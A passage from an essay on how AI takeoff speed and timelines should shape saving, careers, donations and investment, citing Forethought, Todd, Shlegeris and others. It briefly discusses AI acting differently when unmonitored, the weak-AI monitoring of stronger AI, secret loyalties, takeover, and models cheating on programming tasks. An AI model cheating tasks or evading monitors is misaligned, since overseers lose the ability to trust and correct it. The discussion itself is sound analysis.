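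These are reasons to act early, but they don't show that any particular person can make a difference, and they will appeal less to somebody who cares mainly about their own family. Private preparation can also make helping easier. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported that in October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that fear and unclear rules were hindering safety work. Someone with six months' expenses saved can more easily risk losing their job.

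### Who else would do the work

The advice on Issawiki to help others in a FOOM makes sense only if help still works then. Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in 2014 that safety research does more good in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. In a slow takeoff, they expected worry about AI to spread until it attracted at least as much support as climate change does. Total safety work could then grow hundreds of times over. Researchers would also see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. In a fast takeoff, few of those extra researchers would join in time, so the work of each person who started early would matter more.

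Suppose each doubling of the total work on safety adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, which is a reasonable guess when nobody knows how hard the problem is. If a fast takeoff leaves time for only 100 researcher-years of work, one more researcher-year adds about 0.07 points. If a slow takeoff allows 10,000, one more adds about 0.0007 points, a hundred times less.

The result changes if people know roughly how hard the problem is. If it needed about 1,000 researcher-years, one extra year would achieve almost nothing whether the total was 100, far too few, or 10,000, more than enough. Early work may also address the wrong kind of AI, and a fast takeoff would leave no time to redo it. If Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, some of today's language model research may not apply to it.

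Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded, however, that anyone who can influence how AI develops should push for a slow takeoff, because far more safety work would get done in one. So a researcher might reasonably study a problem that matters most in a fast takeoff while supporting policies that make one less likely.

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that speed also changes which research is worth doing. He reasoned that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about extinction would do most of the alignment research that ever happens. They could work as scientists normally do, by finding an unsolved technical problem and trying to solve it.

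In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems would show up first in weaker AI that is already a big part of the economy. Companies would assign large teams to these problems because they need their products to work. Shlegeris describes outsiders in this scenario as collaborating across time with a much larger number of later researchers, who may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. To choose a project, outsiders have to predict what those researchers will find obvious and what they will neglect.

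He had misjudged several alignment methods for this reason, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge the answers, and using today's AI to help people evaluate the next system. He had thought only alignment researchers would come up with these ideas. He later decided that companies would obviously use simple versions of them, and that the early research was useful mainly for working out how far such methods could go. He had been assuming a fast takeoff without noticing, even after he was mostly persuaded that takeoff would be slow.

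For example, suppose a company has 200 people working to stop its chatbot leaking customers' data, while only three people in the world study whether AI behaves differently when it detects no monitoring. A new researcher would increase the first group by half a percent and the second by a third. If the problems are equally important and equally hard, joining the second group is a much better choice. In a fast takeoff both groups might be tiny, so the choice would matter less.

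### What companies and governments had done by 2026

The danger looks much more obvious than it did in 2022. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes polling from autumn 2026 in which 64 percent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room with questions.

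Companies have been slower to act on the danger. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to June. The top four received these grades for dealing with present harms and for existential safety, which covers plans and research to keep very powerful AI under control.

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
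| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D- | F |

All four do better on harms that customers and courts can already see, roughly as Shlegeris predicted for a gradual takeoff. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The experts could judge only what companies had disclosed, so the grades may miss good work done in private. But some gaps are matters of fact. OpenAI told the institute that its own staff were already using the model widely when outside safety tests finished. Tests that finish then could be too late in a fast takeoff, because AI would be doing research inside the company to speed up its own development.

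Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their AI became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the system of voluntary commitments began to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Few people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI seem to work on safety full-time. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*) counted about 373 among their more than 11,000 staff, or 3.4 percent. This figure is rough because the companies define safety jobs differently.

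Published research is no better as a measure of the share of AI labs' work that goes to safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) had an AI model classify 378 blog posts and papers by their titles, and found the safety share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that the count missed a separate Anthropic blog about alignment. They also said that companies rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can calculate the true share from public documents.

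The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has committed $25 billion to curing disease and protecting society from AI risks, and has promised to invest at least $1 billion of it by March 2027.

The American government has acted quickly at times but has passed few laws on AI. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model within days of its release, citing national security. In September, six companies signed a voluntary, 308-word White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Under the accord, developers should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "no substitute for hard law".

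Outsiders therefore still have plenty to do, especially on independent checks and on AI that might deliberately work against people. Forethought suggests one organisation to audit models for sabotage and hidden loyalties, and another to offer misaligned AI deals that reward it for revealing its aims and helping with alignment while it is still too weak to take over. Companies may eventually do some of this themselves if takeoff is gradual, but if it is fast, any work not done beforehand probably won't get done.

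### Forethought's comparison of early and late AGI

The date when AGI arrives also affects how much good helping others can do. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares short, medium and long timelines, in which AI might carry out all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought thinks leverage also depends on how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. It thinks people leave this out when they argue that short timelines offer the most leverage because fewer people are working on them and the risk of AI taking over is higher.

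It separates two ways of helping. People can make an AI takeover less likely, or they can improve a future without a takeover, for instance by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of each is a product:

value of reducing takeover risk = cut in the risk × value of a future without takeover

value of improving the future = improvement in its value × chance of avoiding takeover

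Mia and Will each estimated the value of a future without takeover. They treated it as the chance that the future turns out close to the best possible, which requires four things to go right. The table gives Mia's figure for each of the four, then her total and Will's.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group takes nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
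| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Those values survive debate and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Mia's total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will's total | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The first row shows how they reasoned. For 2027, Mia gave the United States an 85 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead, and a 22 percent chance of a coup if it did. China had a 10 percent chance of gaining such a lead, and a 50 percent chance of extreme concentration of power if it did. The combined risk of a coup or extreme concentration of power is about 24 percent (0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50), which leaves a 76 percent chance of avoiding both. For 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10 percent, partly because takeoff would be slower, but China's chance of leading rises to 30 percent.

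If AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027, the future is worth 29 percent more by Mia's estimates and 54 percent more by Will's. Forethought summarises this as 30 to 50 percent. The last column has an error, since Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it reduces 2035's lead over 2045 from 93 percent to about 75 percent, which doesn't change the ranking.

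Suppose someone could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. At the top of Forethought's range, they would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do more good than in 2035. That figure doesn't account for how likely each date is. If they thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027, they would have to cut the risk by more than 3 points.

Forethought calls the work a rough research note and is unsure of its numbers. Mia and Will at first expected longer timelines to score higher. They now think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put short timelines on top. The results depend heavily on their guess that China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 50 percent by 2045, so someone who doubts this would rate late AGI more highly. The general argument doesn't depend on these numbers, because preventing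 a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better.

Forethought recommends that people trying to reduce takeover risk focus on scenarios in which AI research is automated within two to ten years. It advises those who can work on the problem directly to plan for the early part of that range, and funders for the later part. For people trying to improve a future without takeover, it tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios in which automation takes ten years or more, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare.

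### How takeoff speed comes into the estimate

Forethought compares arrival dates for AGI, and takeoff speed matters to its advice because it expects later takeoffs to be slower, for two reasons. First, AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories, and will probably automate the faster of these processes first. An early takeoff would therefore come mostly from better software, while a later one would depend more on building factories. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will take longer to arrive and will improve more slowly afterwards.

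Forethought thinks a fast takeoff makes AI takeover more likely, so safety work has more risk to remove. But a fast takeoff also makes that risk harder to remove, because the most promising safeguards use weaker, trusted AI to monitor stronger AI, which works poorly if the stronger AI improves too quickly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument for concentrating on fast takeoffs holds only if the shortage of other researchers outweighs this difficulty.

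A late takeoff could still be fast, as in Byrnes's forecast. This table gives inferences about what each combination of date and speed means for someone who wants to help.

| Takeoff | Work | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Soon and fast | Only people who can start almost at once contribute | Hard to spend well in time |
| Soon and gradual | People can start now and learn during the takeoff | Could soon pay for AI researchers |
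| Late and fast | Long training pays off, if it suits the AI that arrives | Can grow for years, but donors must spend it before takeoff |
| Late and gradual | Long training pays off, but many other people join in | Can grow for years, then pay for AI researchers |

### People who can start now and people who need training

Experienced researchers and officials have the best reason to plan for a takeoff that is soon and fast. Forethought thinks short timelines would leave the field with more money than skilled people to spend it on. Experienced people also probably have more influence now than they will later, because many of them work at or with today's leading companies. A later AI project might be run by a government or based in China, and its leaders might be much less willing to listen to them.

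A student can do very little by the end of 2027. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026, Benjamin Todd said that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. But AI safety becomes less neglected over time, so the same help does less good. Todd advises planning for the year in which the two trends balance.

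The invented figures below illustrate this. Each total is the person's ability to help multiplied by the value of a unit of help if AGI arrives in that year.

| AGI arrives in | Value of a unit of help | Graduate's ability | Graduate's total | Official's ability | Official's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 2030 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 | 132 |
| 2033 | 3 | 12 | 36 | 24 | 72 |
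| 2037 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Before accounting for how likely each year is, the graduate should plan for 2033 and the official for 2027. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd thinks most people still have time to improve their position unless they hold the most extreme views about short timelines.

Twelve years after his argument with Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord estimated in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* how much value long projects lose. His example is a book that needs five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI. The main reason to choose something quicker is that work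 on AI safety is more neglected now than it probably will be later.

A gradual takeoff gives people in training extra time. Suppose a student needs six years to become a useful researcher, and AGI arrives after five. If takeoff lasts two months, she never contributes. If it lasts five years, she has four years to help, although AI may by then do much of what she trained for. So a student who expects a fast takeoff should look for something useful to do within a year or two, while one who expects a gradual takeoff can choose a longer course.

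Many people can help without years of training. Todd says that organisations working on AI risk are short of people who can manage, hire, keep accounts or talk to the press. Someone with experience in another field could move into a job like that within a couple of months. In a fast takeoff, an experienced accountant may therefore help more than a promising physics student.

### Money

Money is harder to spend well when takeoff is fast. Forethought doubts that funders could spend tens of billions of dollars well if AI research were automated by the end of 2027, because new organisations and researchers take time to become useful. With longer to prepare, donors can pay for training, start organisations and try several approaches, and their resources may also grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year.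 At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight years.

A gradual takeoff could also let donors pay AI to do research. Once AI can do a job safely, a donor can run as many equally skilled copies as they can afford, without having to find or train anyone. Forethought says funders should be ready to spend far more than $100 million on running AI to get its help with big strategic questions a few months sooner. Donors would have to hold money back until such AI exists. In a fast takeoff, the period when AI is useful enough to hire but not yet out of control might last only weeks, and a donor who had waited for it could miss it.

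Donors can spend a lot of money quickly on elections, and Curi (2026) reported on such spending in October in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, wrote that committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of funding shortly before the November midterm elections. A rival committee that opposes AI regulation had started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the latest quarter. Campaign money can change a vote within weeks, but the winners still need months or years to pass laws. Forethought thinks that supporting candidates for junior offices makes most sense if AGI is at least a decade away, because those candidates need time to rise.

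If Joe expects a fast takeoff soon and has money but no relevant skills, he should give now rather than save to give more later, and choose something that can use the money this year, such as an existing research team that has already found someone to hire. Maria expects gradual disruption, so she can give some money now to train people and invest the rest until she can see which problems companies and governments are neglecting. A donor who agrees with Byrnes could invest for some years, but would have to give the money away while life still seemed normal, without knowing how many normal years were left.

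## The view that one plan should cover every speed

Some people look for a plan that does tolerably well at every takeoff speed, so that they don't stake too much on one. If Joe gives his money away because he expects a fast takeoff, and takeoff turns out to be gradual, he could lose his job and have little to live on for years. If Maria saves for a long disruption and AI changes everything in a month, she would regret holding the money back.

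### Living as if little will change

Zvi Mowshowitz argued for one plan to cover every speed in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He thought that AGI, if it came reasonably soon, would very likely destroy everything people value. He still told readers that "Normal Life is Worth Living", because an ordinary future might happen anyway and people feel calmer if they are ready for one. He added that living for the moment stops being fun after a few months, and that even the most pessimistic forecasts left people years to get through.

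He advised people to save almost as much as they otherwise would, have children if they want them, and do the most important things on their bucket list early. Americans can withdraw retirement savings in an emergency in about a week for a 10 percent penalty plus tax, so Joe's savings could still help him if a disruption comes before he retires. People who stay healthy and solvent can also help others more if they later get the chance.

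Mowshowitz gives the example of the RAND Corporation's nuclear war planners, who didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them. He doesn't think they were obviously crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. But nuclear war never came, and the planners who reached old age could have used the money.

Mowshowitz advised against large debts, except for a mortgage. Someone who takes out a ten-year loan has to be able to repay it, unless they are nearly certain that the world will have changed beyond recognition by then. Todd was more open to borrowing in 2024, and suggested long-term debt at a fixed rate might pay off in an AI boom. Mowshowitz's advice is older than today's AI, but Ben Norman still recommended it to readers of *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters?* in July 2026.

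Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, reached a similar conclusion in *Personal AI Planning* (2024). He expected serious changes within two to five years, yet he saved for retirement and booked dance gigs a year ahead. Like Norman, he thought private choices would matter little if everyone ended up rich or dead, so he planned his private life for a future in which AI turned out to be no bigger than the internet. His main adjustment was to avoid tying up money, and he wondered whether buying solar panels had been a mistake.

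Joe can use this reasoning to decide how to prepare, but not how much. He can ignore the 70 percent chance he gives to a fast takeoff and ask what suits the other 30 percent, in which an ordinary future is twice as likely as gradual disruption. That points towards a pension and some cash. But he can't spend or give away the money he saves, and those uses would still have value if takeoff were fast. So he has to consider all the scenarios when deciding how much to save.

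In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at an AI company, similarly advised young people who can't affect the chance of doom to take common-sense precautions, like wearing a seat belt, and concentrate on the futures they can influence. One commenter replied that most people can't afford to hedge against every possible world, and can't rely on experts who disagree about which one is coming. The objection is strong for a graduate with no savings, who may have to choose between paying for a course and keeping an emergency fund.

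The forum post *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) offers a simpler rule, which is to take only steps that would be worthwhile even if nothing transformative happened for fifteen years, such as saving money, staying healthy, learning broad skills and building a wide network. The rule protects people from expensive mistakes, but it is a little too strict, because a $50 item that helps only in an AI disaster may still be worth buying if it would help enough.

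### Todd's three scenarios

Benjamin Todd applies the same idea to careers. In his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described three scenarios:

- AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2030.
- Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s.
- Today's methods stop working well, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

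These scenarios differ mainly in when AGI arrives, but speed matters too. In the first scenario, AI that improves its own software might make five years of progress in one year.

Some people think everyone should act as if the first scenario were certain, because they could change course later if they were wrong. Todd weighs the value of helping early against the ability to help more later, which instead suggests planning for a date slightly after the shortest forecast. Young people should lean towards the second scenario, while people who are already established can concentrate on the first.

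The earlier example of a graduate and an official left out how likely each date was. Suppose the chances are 30 percent for 2027, 30 percent for 2030, 20 percent for 2033 and 20 percent for 2037. Multiplying the totals by these chances gives the graduate 3, 7.2, 7.2 and 4, so 2030 is now as good a target as 2033. The official gets 60, 39.6, 14.4 and 5, and should still plan for 2027.

People can revisit the question as they go. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* advises people to take a relevant job or fellowship now if they can get one, and otherwise to spend one to three years building skills. Those who can't change career can donate or help from their current job. Todd suggests reassessing after a year or two. According to SuperDataScience, he also recommends "ABZ" planning, in which plan A is the path a person prefers, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is a fallback if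 both fail. Six months of living expenses would make a good plan Z.

In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord stressed that people who are uncertain when advanced AI will arrive shouldn't simply plan for the date that suits them best. He thinks governments should prepare for AI that arrives early while also building treaties and institutions that take many years. Doing both at once is harder for an individual with one career than for a government, which has enough people to work on each.

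### Why a household should spread its bets and a small donor usually shouldn't

The case for covering several scenarios is strongest when the goal is a person's own welfare, because money has diminishing returns. Suppose Nadia has $40,000 to set aside. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will take her job, in which case she will need cash. Otherwise she will need a bigger pension. To keep the example simple, assume each kind of saving is useful in only one of these futures.

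| Each further $10,000 | Benefit if she needs it | Expected benefit as cash (60%) | Expected benefit as pension (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Third | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The four largest expected benefits add up to 16, and Nadia gets them by putting $20,000 into each kind of saving. If she put everything into cash because she thinks she will probably lose her job, her total would be only 12.

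Now suppose she has another $40,000 to give away. One project helps only if takeoff is gradual, which she thinks is 60 percent likely, and another helps only if it is fast. Each $10,000 brings strangers 10 units of benefit if it goes to the right project. Her fourth $10,000 does about as much good as her first, because her whole gift is a tiny part of what the field receives. Giving everything to the first project has an expected benefit of 24 units, compared with 20 for splitting the gift equally.

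If Nadia gives everything to one project, her gift has a 40 percent chance of achieving nothing. That would be a serious problem if the strangers depended only on her, as her household does, but other people are giving too.

Leverage can also make it better to donate to work on the less likely scenario. If the fast-takeoff project would do three times as much good per dollar, each $10,000 given to it would have an expected benefit of 12, compared with 6 for the other project, so Nadia should give it the whole $40,000. She can therefore reasonably prepare her household for a gradual takeoff while donating only to work that matters in a fast one.

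Kaufman's household does something like this. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he reports that the household gave away $142,488 in 2025, or 81 percent of its adjusted gross income. It withdrew $72,000 from ordinary savings to do so, but still put $51,564 into retirement accounts. He has since decided to stop the retirement contributions and donate more.

The household can afford this because it already has a large safety margin. If it paid off the mortgage, it would have about $1 million left. Withdrawing 4 percent a year and renting out parts of the house would bring in roughly $100,000 a year before tax and running costs.

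Kaufman expects additional savings to improve his family's life only if the world stays fairly normal. But he gives a 35 percent chance to "weird futures" for 2028, in which people are alive but things aren't clearly good. He recognises that a bad future short of extinction is the largest risk to his plan, but doubts that moderately higher savings would help much. His doubt is plausible for a family with $1 million, but much less so for one with $5,000.

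The reasoning about gifts also applies to work. Todd thinks people who work on one cause should usually donate to it too, unless extra money achieves much less there than extra workers do.

### When donors should spread their gifts

Very large donors face diminishing returns. Suppose two fields each receive $100 million, and the next dollar has an expected benefit of 6 in the first and 4 in the second. Suppose also that doubling a field's total funding halves the expected benefit of its next dollar. A gift of $40,000 barely changes these benefits, so it should all go to the first field. Someone with $100 million should give $80 million to the first and $20 million to the second, because the next dollar would then have the same expected benefit in either.

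A small donor can be in the same position if the recipient is small. A $40,000 gift could double the budget of a new group with one part-time employee, and the group might not be able to use a second one.

Doubting one's own judgement is a weaker reason to split a gift. Even if Nadia isn't sure which project is better, she does more good on average by backing the one that looks better. But if she expects to learn more, she has a reason to give some of the money later.

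*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) works out how to spread a fixed sum over the years before a "singularity", after which Dickens assumes his money won't matter. Early gifts have more time to build on one another, while later ones benefit from better information. Because he isn't sure which effect is stronger, he would like to give an equal amount each year.

A donor who knew the singularity would come in five years would give 20 percent of the original fund a year, or 10 percent if he knew it would come in ten. If he thinks the two dates equally likely, he applies each plan to half the fund, giving 15 percent a year for five years and then 5 percent a year for another five. If the singularity comes after five years, he will have given 75 percent and lost the chance to use the rest.

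Under Dickens's method, a donor with a median forecast of seven years and a wide range of possible dates would give around 20 percent in the first year and less each year after that. He would recalculate before every gift. He left out investment returns and the possibility of a slow takeoff, which could let donors give usefully for longer. A commenter argues for giving sooner because other people will probably donate more as they become richer and more worried about AI.

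Some causes also need steady support. A research team can't offer someone a two-year job if its main donor may leave after the next surprising AI release. A donor who moved all their money whenever their forecast changed could leave several teams unable to hire, so promising one team several years of funding may be better.

### AI shares as insurance against losing a job

A household can also prepare for several scenarios by owning something that gains value when the household most needs money. A computer science student commenting on *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* plans to buy shares in AI companies as protection against the automation of programming.

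Suppose Ana, the translator, thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will take her job. She can put $10,000 into ordinary shares, which will be worth $11,000 either way, or into AI shares, which will be worth $20,000 if AI takes her job and $6,000 if it doesn't. The AI shares will be worth $10,200 on average. But if a dollar is three times as useful to her after she loses her job, the AI shares are worth 22,200 to her (0.3 × 20,000 × 3 + 0.7 × 6,000) and the ordinary shares 17,600. A plumber whose job is safe would do better with the ordinary shares.

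*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) examines how this kind of insurance could affect share prices. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. In the model, there is a small chance each year that AI suddenly raises total consumption by 50 percent while halving the typical investor's share of it. The investor's spending then falls by a quarter, which makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to them. Dividends from AI companies also become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends grow by 20 percent.

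The table gives the price investors would pay per dollar of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of the sudden change | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

AI shares have become expensive, but that doesn't confirm the model, since investors may expect AI companies to earn more. If the model is right, buyers already pay for the insurance through higher prices and lower average returns. The insurance is then worth most to people like Ana, who have more to lose from AI than the typical investor. An engineer at an AI company may depend on the industry for both salary and savings, and could reduce the risk by owning fewer AI shares.

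A commenter told Dickens that specialist AI funds might earn 50 to 100 percent a year, judging by their record. Dickens replied that shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and that he generally assumes 5 percent a year after inflation. Ana's insurance can be worthwhile even if Dickens is right, because its value depends on when AI shares pay as well as how much they pay on average.

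A fast takeoff could leave the insurance worthless or unnecessary.

| Outcome of a fast takeoff | What happens to the insurance |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Nobody is left to collect |
| An AI or a small group takes power and ignores property rights | The shares are worthless |
| Everyone has plenty | The shares may rise, but their owner doesn't need the money |
| The gains go to private companies or to ones that don't exist yet | Shares the public can buy may rise little |
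| Wages collapse, property rights survive and listed companies profit | The insurance pays |

Governments could also make it unnecessary. Chen considers a change that makes the economy ten times as large but halves the typical household's spending. A 30 percent tax on what AI owners consume would leave the household with 3.5 times its original spending, even if the government wasted 27 percent of the revenue.

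Some people object on ethical grounds to buying AI shares as insurance. Mowshowitz argued that buying shares in AI companies gives them more money and speeds up AI, though he made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which already had more cash than they could use. Donors who own AI shares can give more if AI advances quickly, but much of the money for AI safety already comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. If those companies' shares crashed, many donors would have to cut back at the same time.

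AI shares can also fall just as people lose their jobs. If companies stopped investing in AI, the resulting recession could put people out of work in many industries. AI might replace workers without making its developers rich if dozens of companies sold equally good systems at very low prices.

Ana should therefore keep the $33,000 she needs for retraining in cash, and buy AI shares only with money beyond that. Suppose she has $43,000 and puts $10,000 of it in AI shares. She would have $53,000 if she loses her job to AI and the shares double, and $37,000 if she loses it in a crash and the shares fall 60 percent. If she put everything in AI shares, she would have $86,000 in the first case but only $17,200 in the second, too little to finish retraining.

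## What savings would be worth after the transition

Ana's AI shares, Maria's pension and any investments Joe keeps will be useful after the transition only if companies still pay their owners and money still buys things the owners want. Much of the disagreement about saving comes from different estimates of how likely each condition is to hold.

### How people could lose what they own

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, accepts that people may go on using money after AGI. He doubts that having more of it beforehand will mean having more of it afterwards, for several reasons:

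- People may lose control of AI, which would then have no need to respect their property.
- Whoever controls AI may run a command economy, in which planners decide who gets what.
- They may redistribute wealth, either to make people more equal or to reward supporters. Being in favour with the leaders of the winning AI project could then matter more than savings.
- The struggle over AI may lead to a war that destroys property or kills its owners.

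These risks can matter even if none is very likely, because a saver needs to avoid all of them. Suppose a fast takeoff happens and people keep control of AI. Joe's shares keep their value only if no small group seizes power, no war ruins the companies he owns, the government still honours old shares, and those companies benefit from the growth. If each condition has a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four is about 24 percent. It would be higher, up to 70 percent, if the conditions tended to fail together, for example because a coup was the most likely cause of a war.

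*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* applies the same arithmetic to economists' models of the future. If a conclusion depends on ten independent assumptions, each 60 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6 percent. Few conclusions depend on that many independent assumptions. But most of these models, including the one in Trammell and Patel's essay, assume that property rights survive, which a saver can't take for granted.

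### Property and the power to enforce it

A property right is often just a row in a database that a government or company keeps. It is worth something only if the state is able and willing to use force on the owner's behalf, and totalitarian and colonial governments have often been unwilling.

When Patel shared the essay he wrote with Trammell, he predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies. Critics reply that weak owners tend to lose their property to strong rivals, as the Aztecs lost their gold to the Spanish. A chief executive with a superintelligent AI loyal only to him would probably not step down just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. Even an AI that respected contracts might persuade people to sign their property away, much as an adult could persuade a five-year-old. *Post-AGI Economics As If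 Nothing Ever Happens* suggests that adults might need the kind of legal protection children have now.

Guive Assadi thinks AI could have its own reasons to respect human property. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI labs, and he explains his view in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026). By analogy, he argues that the other 49 American states could divide up Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property, since they have the votes to change the constitution and would win a war. He thinks they don't because everyone else would fear being next, and would work and invest less. After the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

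Assadi proposes letting advanced AI systems earn wages and own property, so that they have something to lose. An AI that is useful now will become obsolete when a better one appears, and will then own property without working, just as people will. So it wouldn't want to set a precedent for taking everything from those who are no longer useful.

Filan objects that Alaskans are a lot like other Americans, while people who produce nothing would have little in common with AI systems that do all the work. These systems could protect everyone who is still useful and cut out the rest, especially if upgrades kept the systems useful indefinitely. People could similarly stop killing pigs in the hope that stronger beings would one day treat people the same way, but most don't. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about future AI, while every AI will know that better ones are coming. But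 Filan points out that most people who work on AI risk, who have thought about future AI a great deal, aren't vegetarians either.

Assadi's argument requires AI systems that have goals of their own. borretti.me's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* assumes obedient AI and reaches a worse conclusion for owners. The essay argues that seizing factories was ruinous for Russia because people stopped working hard, whereas obedient AI would keep working for its new owner, so a government would lose nothing by taking over. A government fighting a war for survival would want the factories, and shareholders would be an obstacle. Government officials would lose power later, because states that let AI make the decisions would react faster than states that waited for people.

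The argument that a government would seize private wealth is more convincing for someone who owns an arms company than for someone with a pension. A government that took the savings of millions of voters would gain little in a very rich economy and might lose the next election. It could instead take over the companies and compensate small investors. But savers are protected only as long as voters can remove a government, and an army of obedient machines would make it easier to ignore the voters.

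### The Roman senators

Critics of the race to escape the "permanent underclass" sometimes compare its winners to the Roman senators. Over several centuries, senators used slaves to farm large estates more cheaply than their free neighbours could farm small ones. Many of the neighbours fell into debt, or sold their land and rented it back, and later emperors bound farm workers to the land by law. But the senators relied on soldiers to protect their property, and military leaders, many of them from outside the empire, eventually took their place. By the eighth century no senatorial ruling class remained in the old western empire, although some families had found positions in the Church or under the new kings. The critics expect AI to displace investors in a similar way.

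The comparison applies better to ruling classes than to savers. A senator who bought another estate in AD 100 probably left his grandchildren richer, because his class took centuries to lose its place. Savers today have reason to worry only if AI could bring about a similar decline within a few years, as it could in a fast takeoff. Rome also had sudden changes. When the general Sulla seized power in 82 BC, he had his enemies killed and took their property, and wealth made a senator more of a threat to him. A family with $50,000 in an index fund would be a much less attractive target.

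### Whether present laws could carry over

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the present system could survive even superintelligence. AI companies already train their models to follow a written specification, which roughly requires them to serve users well, obey the law and defer to the company in certain cases, as a good remote worker would. If that training still worked on a superintelligent AI, governments and companies could ask it for advice and keep operating under existing laws. Money could then stay valuable, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system.

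Alexander thinks it would be very hard for an executive to make an AI secretly loyal to himself. The executive would have to replace the alignment staff with people who were both corrupt and extremely competent, hide the change from other employees and the government for months, and stay ahead of every rival company. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to have the staff poison the patients he dislikes.

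One reply is that AI models have been cheating on programming tasks, so training hasn't given them the goal of following the specification, and a superintelligent AI without that goal could do far more than cheat. A document written for chatbots may also contain little guidance on how such an AI should use its power. Another reply is that the executive may not need to act alone. A whole company could use its AI to benefit itself at everyone else's expense, which is easier to imagine than the hospital plot because most employees would gain.

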